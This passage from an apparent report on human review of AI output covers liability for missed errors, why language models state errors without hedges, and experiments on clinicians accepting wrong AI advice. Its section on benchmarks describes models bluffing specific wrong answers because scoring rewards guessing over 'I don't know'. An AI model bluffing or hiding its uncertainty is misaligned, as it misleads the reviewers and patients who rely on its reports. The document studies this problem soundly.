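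The phrase "as intended" could make the protection narrower than it sounds. If the instructions tell doctors to check every result, a doctor who missed an error may not have used the product as intended. A law that protected doctors regardless of how they checked would be too broad. Lawton and colleagues discuss another proposal, for clinicians and software companies to pay into a shared insurance scheme for AI-related harm. In a European Society of Radiology survey, 41 percent of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for an AI system's harmful outcome, and 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

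### When is it fair to blame the reviewer?

Blaming the radiologist in the invented case is fair only if they could reasonably have been expected to do better, which depends first on what they knew. Lawton and colleagues give the example of a clinician who does not know that a diabetes system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. The provider or the hospital deserves most of the blame if it knew of a similar weakness in the chest-scan system and kept it from the radiologist.

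The radiologist also needed enough time to look at the images properly, and the authority to reject the draft or stop the queue without being punished. A radiologist who could have asked for more time but signed anyway bears some of the blame, though the hospital bears much more if it had refused such requests.

The radiologist should answer for the miss only if they also had a realistic chance of finding the tumour. Safety investigators use a "substitution test", which asks whether a competent colleague in the same position would probably have made the same mistake. To run one, the hospital could mix the scan and its AI-generated draft into the ordinary work of ten other radiologists, at the same pace and without telling them the outcome. If seven missed the tumour, disciplining the radiologist who happened to receive this patient would be unfair and would do little to prevent the next miss.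 If nine found it, the radiologist would have much more to explain. Ten readers give only a rough estimate. The measured miss rates in later chapters show why an investigator shouldn't just assume that a careful expert would have noticed the tumour.

A court might still find the radiologist negligent where this test excuses them. *Wilsher* did not lower the standard of care for inexperience, and a tired or hurried doctor cannot count on a lower standard either. If seven of ten colleagues missed the tumour because the hospital allowed forty seconds per scan, the patient's better claim is against the hospital for setting that pace.

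## Why do AI systems state errors confidently, and how does the wording affect readers?

Reviewers with little time would find more errors if AI systems marked the doubtful statements in their analysis. In the London patient's summary, the diagnoses of angina and diabetes were both false, but only angina was hedged, so a reviewer who checked only the hedged diagnosis would have missed the error about diabetes.

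Hedges are phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not sure" that tell readers how far to trust a statement. Models often omit them when they are needed, partly because of how developers test and train models. Even when a model can estimate its own uncertainty reasonably well, its ordinary wording may not reflect that estimate.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of getting each of ten questions right. If it guesses every time, it will score about three points and make about seven errors. If it answers "I don't know" every time, it will make no errors but score zero. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

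In a 2025 paper, OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai and three co-authors examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The paper likens the models to students who bluff in an exam. Bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn", because a vague answer earns no points. When the researchers asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

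Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can reproduce only those in its training text. The paper's theory predicts that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, the model will get at least 20 percent of them wrong after its first stage of training. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because they appear constantly in the text. Professional documents, however, are full of one-off details, such as the docket number of an obscure case.

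A follow-up paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how scoring models by accuracy can favour the less reliable one. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined more often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but also withheld some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

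The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and state the deduction in the question. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $t$, a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 90 percent, an error costs nine points. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini once the questions stated their scoring rules. This rewards a model for declining a whole question, however, while a reviewer of a clinical summary needs a hedge on the one doubtful sentence out of forty.

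### Calibration

Measuring calibration means comparing stated confidence with actual accuracy at each level of confidence. Suppose a system gives 100 diagnoses with 90 percent confidence and 75 of them are right. It gives another 100 with 60 percent confidence and 55 are right. It is overconfident by 15 percentage points in the first group and by 5 in the second. Researchers often summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error, which is their average, weighted by the number of statements in each group:

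$$\text{ECE} = \frac{100}{200}\times 0.15 + \frac{100}{200}\times 0.05 = 0.10$$

A reviewer can use an AI system's stated confidence to find errors only if that confidence is lower on wrong statements than on right ones, which researchers call discrimination. Good calibration alone does not ensure this. A system that is right 80 percent of the time and attaches "80 percent confident" to every statement is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help the reviewer decide which statements to check first.

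The first stage of training tends to produce good calibration. If a model gave a 90 percent probability to continuations that occur only 70 percent of the time, lowering that probability would improve its predictions, so training tends to lower it. Plots that OpenAI published for GPT-4 show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage and less so after the reinforcement learning that followed.

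In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The ratings are often based on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people tend to choose the more confident-sounding answer, training will favour a confident tone whether or not the content justifies it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues argue in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) that this kind of training can penalise expressions of uncertainty.

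Deployers can partly reverse the effect with a line in the prompt. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had people rate how much confidence different hedges convey, then used the ratings to score models' answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's wording had a calibration error of 48 percentage points. Telling the model to hedge when uncertain reduced this to 34 points, but the wording would still be badly overconfident on questions this hard.

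### Uncertainty that does not reach the words

A model's computed probabilities can differ from the confidence it reports when asked. In a puzzle task from *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), a person describes a piece and the model has to pick it out of 24 similar ones. GPT-4.1 picked the right piece 53 percent of the time, but the probabilities it computed while naming the piece averaged 97 percent. When the researchers separately asked the model to spread its confidence over all the pieces, it gave the chosen piece 55 percent on average, close to its actual accuracy.

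The model could therefore produce a realistic estimate on request, but its ordinary messages rarely showed doubt. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5 percent of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2 percent and GPT-5 on 16.7 percent. The model often just repeated the person's vague description back to them.

Even the confidence estimate given on request was better at calibration than at distinguishing right choices from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong choice were compared, the right one had the higher confidence about 65 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. The estimate also reflected some causes of error much more than others. Vaguer instructions raised both the error rate and the stated uncertainty. Adding lookalike pieces raised the error rate from 19 to 50 percent but barely changed the uncertainty, because the model was almost as confident when it chose a lookalike as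 when it chose the right piece. If the same holds for text, a model is especially unlikely to hedge when it confuses two similar drug names.

Hedges might still be useful if each model used them in its own consistent way, so that readers could learn what its "probably" means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by generating more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted the sentence. They then averaged this confidence for each hedging phrase. When they used a phrase's average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences, it was off by 8 to 16 percentage points on the same kind of question and by 12 to 29 points on other kinds.

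Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. A reviewer who has learned what "likely" means in a model's contract summaries shouldn't assume it means the same in its medical summaries.

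Giving the model the right numbers does not solve the problem either. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated predictions on topics such as cancer, floods and restaurants, and had them describe each with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase for a repeated prediction, but stronger phrases did not reliably go with higher probabilities. They did even worse at describing how certain a prediction was. Supplying the summary statistics directly did not fix this, which suggests that the models err partly when turning numbers into words. Most of the models were small, but one was GPT-5.4. A hospital that uses a language model to explain another system's risk score should also display the score.

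### High accuracy still leaves unhedged errors

Better models make fewer mistakes, but their average accuracy can make them seem more reliable than they are. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, 16 answers in all. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent on this stricter test.

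If errors occurred at random, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61 percent of the time, because $0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest from questions that it got right on only some attempts. Success on one case is therefore limited evidence of success on a nearly identical one, so a lawyer who has checked a tool's summary of one lease cannot assume that it summarized the next one as accurately.

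About three quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. The nine best models answered every question correctly in 83 to 97 percent of text-only groups, compared with 64 to 89 percent of groups with images. The exam provides little direct evidence about medical scans or legal research, since its questions are elementary and the researchers selected them because some model had failed them. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and overlooked a changed detail or false premise, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different. A model could make a similar error in medicine by recommending the usual drug for a patient whose kidney disease rules it out.

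Most of the wrong answers expressed no doubt and offered no alternative. Kelly and colleagues had another model label one wrong answer for each question that a model had failed. It found expressions of doubt or alternative answers in 39 percent of cases for Anthropic's models, 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. A second labelling model gave lower figures (26, 10 and 6 percent) but the same order. Because nobody labelled the right answers, these figures do not show whether Anthropic's models hedge more when they are wrong or just hedge more often in general.

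### How hedges and uncertainty displays affect readers

Readers respond strongly to stated confidence. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on 4 percent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92 percent of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". They also relied on 68 percent of answers that began "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence.

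Two other studies showed that wording can affect how well people judge a model, as well as how much they trust it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model's wrong answers to medical questions, while impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers with ordinary explanations, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

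Later experiments show that more detailed warnings can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 lay people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, which were wrong half the time. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw each word shaded by the model's uncertainty about it. The fourth saw the reasoning as a diagram, with a score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it.

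Shading uncertain words raised agreement with the AI system from 67 to 73 percent, possibly because the unshaded words looked safe by comparison. The shading also measures how predictable a word is, not whether it is true. If a model could equally well write "roughly" or "about", it will assign each a lower probability, even though the choice doesn't affect the facts.

The diagram reduced checking but did not change agreement. People clicked a link on 32 percent of questions, down from 56 percent, and searched the web on 25 percent, down from 34 percent. Seeing the arguments laid out with scores may have felt like a substitute for looking them up. One participant said they verified nothing because the tool had summarised "all key information". No display improved the accuracy of people's final answers, which stayed between 62 and 66 percent.

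A deployer that adds confidence scores to help its reviewers could therefore lead them to consult the primary evidence less. Reviewers with professional training may react differently from lay people. A later chapter covers a trial of traffic-light confidence ratings with physicians, along with review procedures.

### Do the hedges fall on the errors?

Poelitz and colleagues separated the effect of hedging from the effect of placing hedges correctly. They asked 210 people to watch recordings of the puzzle and say whether they would accept each of the model's moves. In these recordings, the model had chosen the right piece only 36 percent of the time. Some participants saw the model's original messages, and another group saw those messages along with the board. Others saw versions that added a precise description of the chosen piece, with or without hedges.

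In one version, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In another, they hedged wherever the model's own uncertainty was high. The last column below gives $d'$, calculated from the group averages using the formula from the first chapter, with anything other than acceptance counted as a rejection. A value of zero means that people could not tell right moves from wrong ones.

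| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% | 0.0 |
| Message with a precise description | 57% | 79% | 0.6 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 36% | 74% | 1.0 |
| Description, with hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% | 0.3 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% | 0.9 |

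The researchers' hedges on wrong moves cut acceptance of those moves from 59 to 34 percent. The model's own hedges also appeared on some right moves, and cut acceptance of those from 87 to 49 percent, though this drop comes from only 13 moves and the researchers did not test it for statistical significance. Participants who saw the model's own hedges were more suspicious overall but, on these averages, worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than those who saw only the description. This difference could be due to chance, but the model's hedges clearly helped less than the researchers' well-placed ones.

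This is because the model placed its hedges only slightly better than at random. About 69 percent of them fell on wrong moves, while about 64 percent of all moves were wrong. No real product can copy the version that used the correct answers, because a system that could identify its wrong statements could correct them.

The precise description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and left acceptance of right ones unchanged. It worked without an estimate of uncertainty because people could compare the piece in the description with the piece they had asked for. Similarly, a reader can check a medical note against the patient's record if it gives the drug, the dose and the date of the prescription, but not if it gives only "continues usual medication".

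Readers look for signs of error besides hedges. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 daily users of AI to mark doubtful passages in long generated texts. Both very specific details and vague explanations made them suspicious. When they lacked background knowledge, they tended to distrust the whole text without being able to point to a particular claim. The researchers then built a tool that ranks the passages most worth checking, explains the concern about each and suggests what to do. In a trial with 18 people, checking was more efficient with the tool than with confidence marks alone, though the tool still depends on directing people to the right passages.

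### What an unhedged sentence tells a reviewer

An AI system's hedged statements can be wrong more often than its unhedged ones, even when most of its errors carry no hedge. Suppose a system produces 1,000 statements, 50 of them wrong. Assume it hedges 14 percent of the wrong ones, the rate Kelly and colleagues found for Google's models on much easier material, and 4 percent of the right ones, a figure chosen for illustration. It would then hedge 7 wrong statements and 38 right ones. About 16 percent of the hedged statements would be wrong, compared with about 4.5 percent of the unhedged ones, but 43 of the 50 errors would carry no hedge.

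| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedged** | 7 | 38 | 16% |
| **Unhedged** | 43 | 912 | 4.5% |

A hedged statement is more than three times as likely to be wrong as an unhedged one, so it is worth checking. But unhedged statements are only slightly safer than average, with an error rate of 4.5 percent compared with 5 percent for all statements. If the system hedged 39 percent of its errors, the highest rate in the exam, about 30 of the 50 errors would still be unhedged.

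A deployer can replace these figures with its own by checking a sample of outputs against the primary evidence and measuring the error rate separately for hedged and unhedged statements. If the two rates are similar, the hedges don't help reviewers decide where to look. Even with the better-placed hedges in the table, a hospital whose staff checked only the hedged statements would miss 43 of the 50 errors.

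## How often do experts accept AI output that is wrong?

Estimates of how often experts accept wrong output range from about 7 to 80 percent in experiments with doctors and other health professionals, partly because the researchers counted different things. Some counted every wrong answer that followed wrong advice, while others used the narrower definition from the first chapter and counted only answers that the advice had changed from right to wrong.

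### Wrong ratings on mammograms

In one of the best-known experiments, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The rating influences next steps such as a follow-up examination or a biopsy. For each image, the radiologists were shown a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

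When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose correctly on 19.8 percent of the mammograms, moderately experienced radiologists on 24.8 percent and very experienced radiologists on 45.5 percent. Inexperienced radiologists were also more easily swayed than the others by suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was.

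The experiment compares mammograms that had correct suggestions with different mammograms that had wrong ones. It does not show how many of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions the radiologists would have rated correctly with no suggestion. But those 12 would have had to be far harder than the rest to explain a fall in correct ratings from 80 percent to 20 percent. A radiologist could also have given a wrong rating without choosing the suggested category.

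AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment that measured how often radiologists followed wrong AI advice. Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and his colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly moved 30 percent of a real AI system's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. When radiologists saw the altered rating before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings, or 36 percent. When they saw it afterwards, they revised a correct first reading towards it in 61 of 180, or 34 percent.

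Radiologists often disagree about neighbouring categories even without AI, so some of the 65 ratings that followed the AI may be ones the same radiologist would have given without it.

### The same reviewers with and without AI

Researchers can measure how much harm wrong output does by having the same people read the same cases with and without it. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas. The system made the errors itself, but the researchers had chosen the cases so that it was wrong on 28 of the 60.

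The system had failed to mark 14 of the cancers. The median reader found 71 percent of these (about ten) without AI, but only 39 percent (five or six) with it. When a reader using AI misses a cancer that the system failed to mark, the mistake is called an omission error.

The readers correctly cleared 21 percent of 14 cancer-free mammograms that the system had wrongly marked when they worked without AI, and 39 percent when they worked with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. Only two did so with AI, even though the system had placed three marks on the images. The marks' low suspicion scores of 10 and 35 percent may have reassured the readers.

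The readers called fewer of these images suspicious in the second round, which could explain both the drop in cancers found and the drop in false alarms. Because the reading with AI always came second, the study cannot fully separate the effect of the system from the effect of rereading the cases. But rereading alone would not normally be expected to halve the number of cancers found.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 brain scans. Commercial software had raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans. To control for reading order, each radiologist read half of the scans with AI first and the other half without it first.

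Three of the nine were residents, doctors still training as radiologists. Together they gave 30 ratings of the places where the software raised a false alarm. They were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of the 30 ratings without AI, but in only 7 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 9 times without AI and 21 times with it. Three qualified general radiologists went from 18 certain ratings without AI to 14 with it, a change that could be due to chance. Three specialists in brain imaging gave 19 certain ratings both with and without AI.

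The software also helped the residents. They found 69 percent of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A hospital that taught its residents to distrust the software might therefore order fewer unnecessary scans but miss more aneurysms.

Wrong output had a smaller effect in a study of X-rays of the arm and hand. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students, who decided whether each examination showed an abnormality. They answered first without AI, then after seeing a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the AI system, and again after seeing its diagnosis and stated confidence. The system was wrong on 9 of the 21 examinations, in one case with 99.3 percent confidence.

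When the system got an examination wrong, the radiographers' accuracy fell from 69 to 64 percent and the students' from 59 to 49 percent. The effect of wrong output was not statistically significant, and each participant saw only three examinations, often on a phone. When the system got an examination right, the whole group's accuracy rose from 49 to 63 percent.

### Right answers that turn wrong

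When wrong advice leads an expert to change a right answer to a wrong one, medical researchers call it a negative consultation. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. The negative consultation rate was about 7 percent. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates between 6 and 11 percent.

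These low figures are consistent with the mammography results because they exclude cases in which the expert was already wrong without the AI. They are useful for estimating how much damage an AI system adds, but less useful for judging whether a reviewer would catch the system's errors.

The pathologists made half of their estimates under a time limit. The limit did not make negative consultations more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI system still improved the pathologists' overall performance.

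When the answer is a number, a reviewer can also accept part of an error. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40 percent tumour cells, the AI system says 80 percent, and the pathologist settles on 60. The weight the pathologist gave the system's estimate is $(60-40)/(80-40) = 0.5$. If 40 percent was correct, the pathologist has adopted half of the system's error, but a log of edits would show that the pathologist overruled the system.

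Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30 percent of the way towards advice. They also cite a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved 54 percent of the way towards an AI system's figure. In their own experiment, an AI system's estimate influenced the expert's final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

However, experts often keep their own judgement after seeing AI output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) showed ten radiology residents unaltered AI output together with the residents' own earlier ratings. The residents changed 216 of 2,230 ratings (9.7 percent), and their ratings ended slightly closer to the consensus of two experts. Seeing their earlier ratings may have encouraged the residents to keep them.

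### Advice and drafts from language models

Unlike a mark on a scan, a language model's output can include reasons in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary sources.

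The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to two groups of 22. One group received error-free recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second.

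The comparison group had good AI advice, so the difference between the groups combines the harm done by wrong recommendations with the loss of the help that right ones would have given. Suppose the doctors would have scored 80 percent without AI. The flawed advice then lowered their score by about 7 points, and the good advice raised the other group's by about 5. If they would have scored 73 percent alone, the flawed set of recommendations left them no worse off than having none. A third group without AI would have shown how much each effect contributed.

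Other features of the trial could hide part of the effect. The group given flawed advice still received sound advice on three cases, so if its average covers all six, the difference on the altered cases may be roughly twice as large. Consulting the model was also voluntary. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group did so, and the rest could not have been misled by recommendations they never opened.

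Some evidence suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the level without AI. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review of older decision-support systems in which wrong output made an incorrect clinical judgement 26 percent more likely. This is a relative increase, so if doctors would be wrong in 20 percent of cases on their own, they would be wrong in about 25 percent when given wrong output.

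Doctors can also fail to use a model's good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 92 percent.

Many mandatory reviews are more like checking a draft than asking for advice. In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a simulation in which primary-care doctors answered patients' messages using AI-generated drafts, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and that most did not correct the errors. That figure alone does not show whether the doctors would have made fewer mistakes writing the replies from scratch.

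Results were more mixed in the trial of emergency discharge summaries discussed in the first chapter, where doctors caught most errors of one kind but missed most of another. An experiment that plants only one kind of error therefore cannot establish a general detection rate.

### When outcomes contradict the system

A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation may learn from the result and trust the next one less. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors do this. In two experiments, with 105 and 118 doctors, participants treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

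The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. But the doctors gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. In practice, many patients who would have benefited from the drug would not have received it.

Afterwards the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average rating was 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The doctors had enough evidence to notice that the labels were wrong. On average, each treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 others, and could have seen that the two groups recovered at similar rates.

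In the second experiment, the drug had no effect. Seventy percent of patients recovered whether or not they received it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The doctors treated 78 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 percent of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

The AI labels can explain the difference between the two groups of patients, but not necessarily why doctors thought a useless drug worked, because people tend to make that mistake without AI when most patients recover anyway. The experiments also never used labels from a human expert, so they do not show whether doctors trusted AI in particular or would have trusted any official-looking classification.

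Vinas and colleagues acknowledge a more favourable reading. The doctors knew nothing about the disease and did not know whether the system had been validated. In ordinary practice, clinicians have good reason to follow an established classification unless strong evidence contradicts it, so deferring to the labels at the start was sensible. Their ratings at the end, when they had seen 60 outcomes, are harder to defend.

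### The results together

The last column gives the result when the AI output was wrong, with the comparison figure where there is one.

| Task | Reviewers | Wrong output | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms (2023) | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 suggestions | Mammograms with right suggestions | 20 to 46% correct, against 80 to 82% |
| Rating mammograms (2026) | 6 breast radiologists | 30% of ratings, each off by one category | No comparison for this figure | 36% of wrong ratings followed when shown first |
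| Finding breast cancers that AI missed | 10 screening readers | 28 of 60 cases, including 14 missed cancers | Same readers without AI | 39% of the cancers found, against 71% |
| Judging false alarms on brain scans | 9 radiologists | False alarms on 10 of 20 scans | Same radiologists without AI | Certain of no aneurysm: residents 23%, against 63%; brain-imaging specialists 63% both times |
| Reading arm and hand X-rays | 40 radiographers and 54 students | 9 of 21 examinations | Own answers before seeing AI output | Radiographers 64% correct, against 69%; students 49%, against 59% |
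| Estimating tumour cells | 28 pathology experts | Inaccurate estimates among 20 images | Own estimates two weeks earlier | Right answers became wrong at a rate of about 7% |
| Diagnosing written cases | 44 doctors with AI training | 3 of 6 recommendations | Doctors with error-free AI advice | Score of 73%, against 85% |
| Treating fictitious patients | 223 doctors in two experiments | Labels unrelated to recovery | Patients with the opposite label | 89% treated, against 56%; 78%, against 37% |
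| Replying to patients' messages | Primary-care doctors | Some of the AI-generated drafts | No comparison for this figure | Two thirds of erroneous drafts missed |

The rows measure different things, so they should not be averaged. The third and fourth rows give the clearest evidence that AI output changed what reviewers saw or concluded, because the same people judged the same images with and without it.

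### How far the figures apply to ordinary work

In most of these experiments, between 30 and 50 percent of the AI output was wrong. AI systems in routine use are wrong far less often, and this difference affects the results.

First, the number of errors that reach patients would be much smaller than the experimental rates suggest. If a system is wrong on 2 percent of 1,000 cases and reviewers accept 36 percent of its errors, about 7 errors get through, compared with 108 if the system is wrong on 30 percent of cases, as in the Milan experiment. AuntMinnieEurope reports that Pesapane's team regards its results as evidence of the direction of the bias and of whether it can be changed, not as an estimate of how often it occurs in screening.

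Second, reviewers may accept a larger or smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Frequent errors can make people suspicious. The radiographers and students rated their trust in the AI system at about 4 out of 5 before the study and 3.3 afterwards, so a more accurate system might have misled them more often when it was wrong. However, participants who trust a system less may also reject more of its correct output, which a study of wrong output alone would not reveal.

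False alarms are an exception to the rule that AI errors are rarer in practice than in experiments. Kim and colleagues estimate that about 2 percent of people have a brain aneurysm. If software correctly identifies 95 percent of people with an aneurysm and 95 percent of those without one, then among 1,000 people it will flag 19 of the 20 who have one and 49 of the 980 who do not, so almost three quarters of its alarms will be false. A radiologist reviewing those alarms would see an even larger share of errors than the participants in the experiment did. The software would miss only one aneurysm in the 1,000 scans.

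The experimental tasks also leave out much of what doctors do in practice. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question, order a test or consult a colleague, and often knows the patient's history. Any of these could expose an error that isn't apparent from a written case. But the experiments also lacked the interruptions and competing tasks of a ward, which could make errors harder to notice.

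Participants in these experiments could not harm a patient or be sued, so they may have checked less carefully than they would at work. Or they may have checked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching. The prospect of a penalty would not necessarily make reviewers reject more wrong output. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI alarm for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Their concern is consistent with the results in the chapter on liability, where mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had overruled a correct AI warning.

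Several studies had very few participants, which matters most when researchers divide them by experience. In Pesapane's experiment, the least experienced pair of radiologists followed 41.7 percent of the wrong ratings shown first, and the most experienced pair followed 30 percent. Each pair had 60 such readings, so the difference is seven readings. The aneurysm study had three radiologists at each experience level.

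Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or from designs with serious limitations, and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. The same review describes much larger trials of AI assistance with favourable results. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists using AI can therefore be worse at finding the cancers that the system misses and still find more cancers overall, if the system helps them find enough of the others.

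All of the experiments above involve medicine, and most involve images. Even within medical imaging, no comparable experiment has given ultrasound operators deliberately wrong suggestions while they were scanning, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*.

The court cases in the chapter on professional duties show that lawyers and judges sign documents containing AI errors, but not how often, partly because nobody counts the errors that lawyers corrected before filing. The medical rates cannot be assumed to apply to law, finance, audit or intelligence work. A radiologist has the primary evidence on the screen beside the AI system's marks, while an auditor may have to request a contract or an analyst may have to trace a report to its origin. That difference alone could make accepting wrong output more common in those fields. But a lawyer can confirm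 that a case exists with a single search, while a radiologist has no quick way to check whether a faint shadow is a tumour.

### What expertise protects against

Experience helps most clearly when the system points to something the reviewer can inspect. The false alarms in the aneurysm study were vessel loops and other normal structures that can resemble an aneurysm. Specialists in brain imaging have seen many of these, and the ratings of the three in the study hardly changed. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that pathologists with more professional experience, and those who were more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI system.

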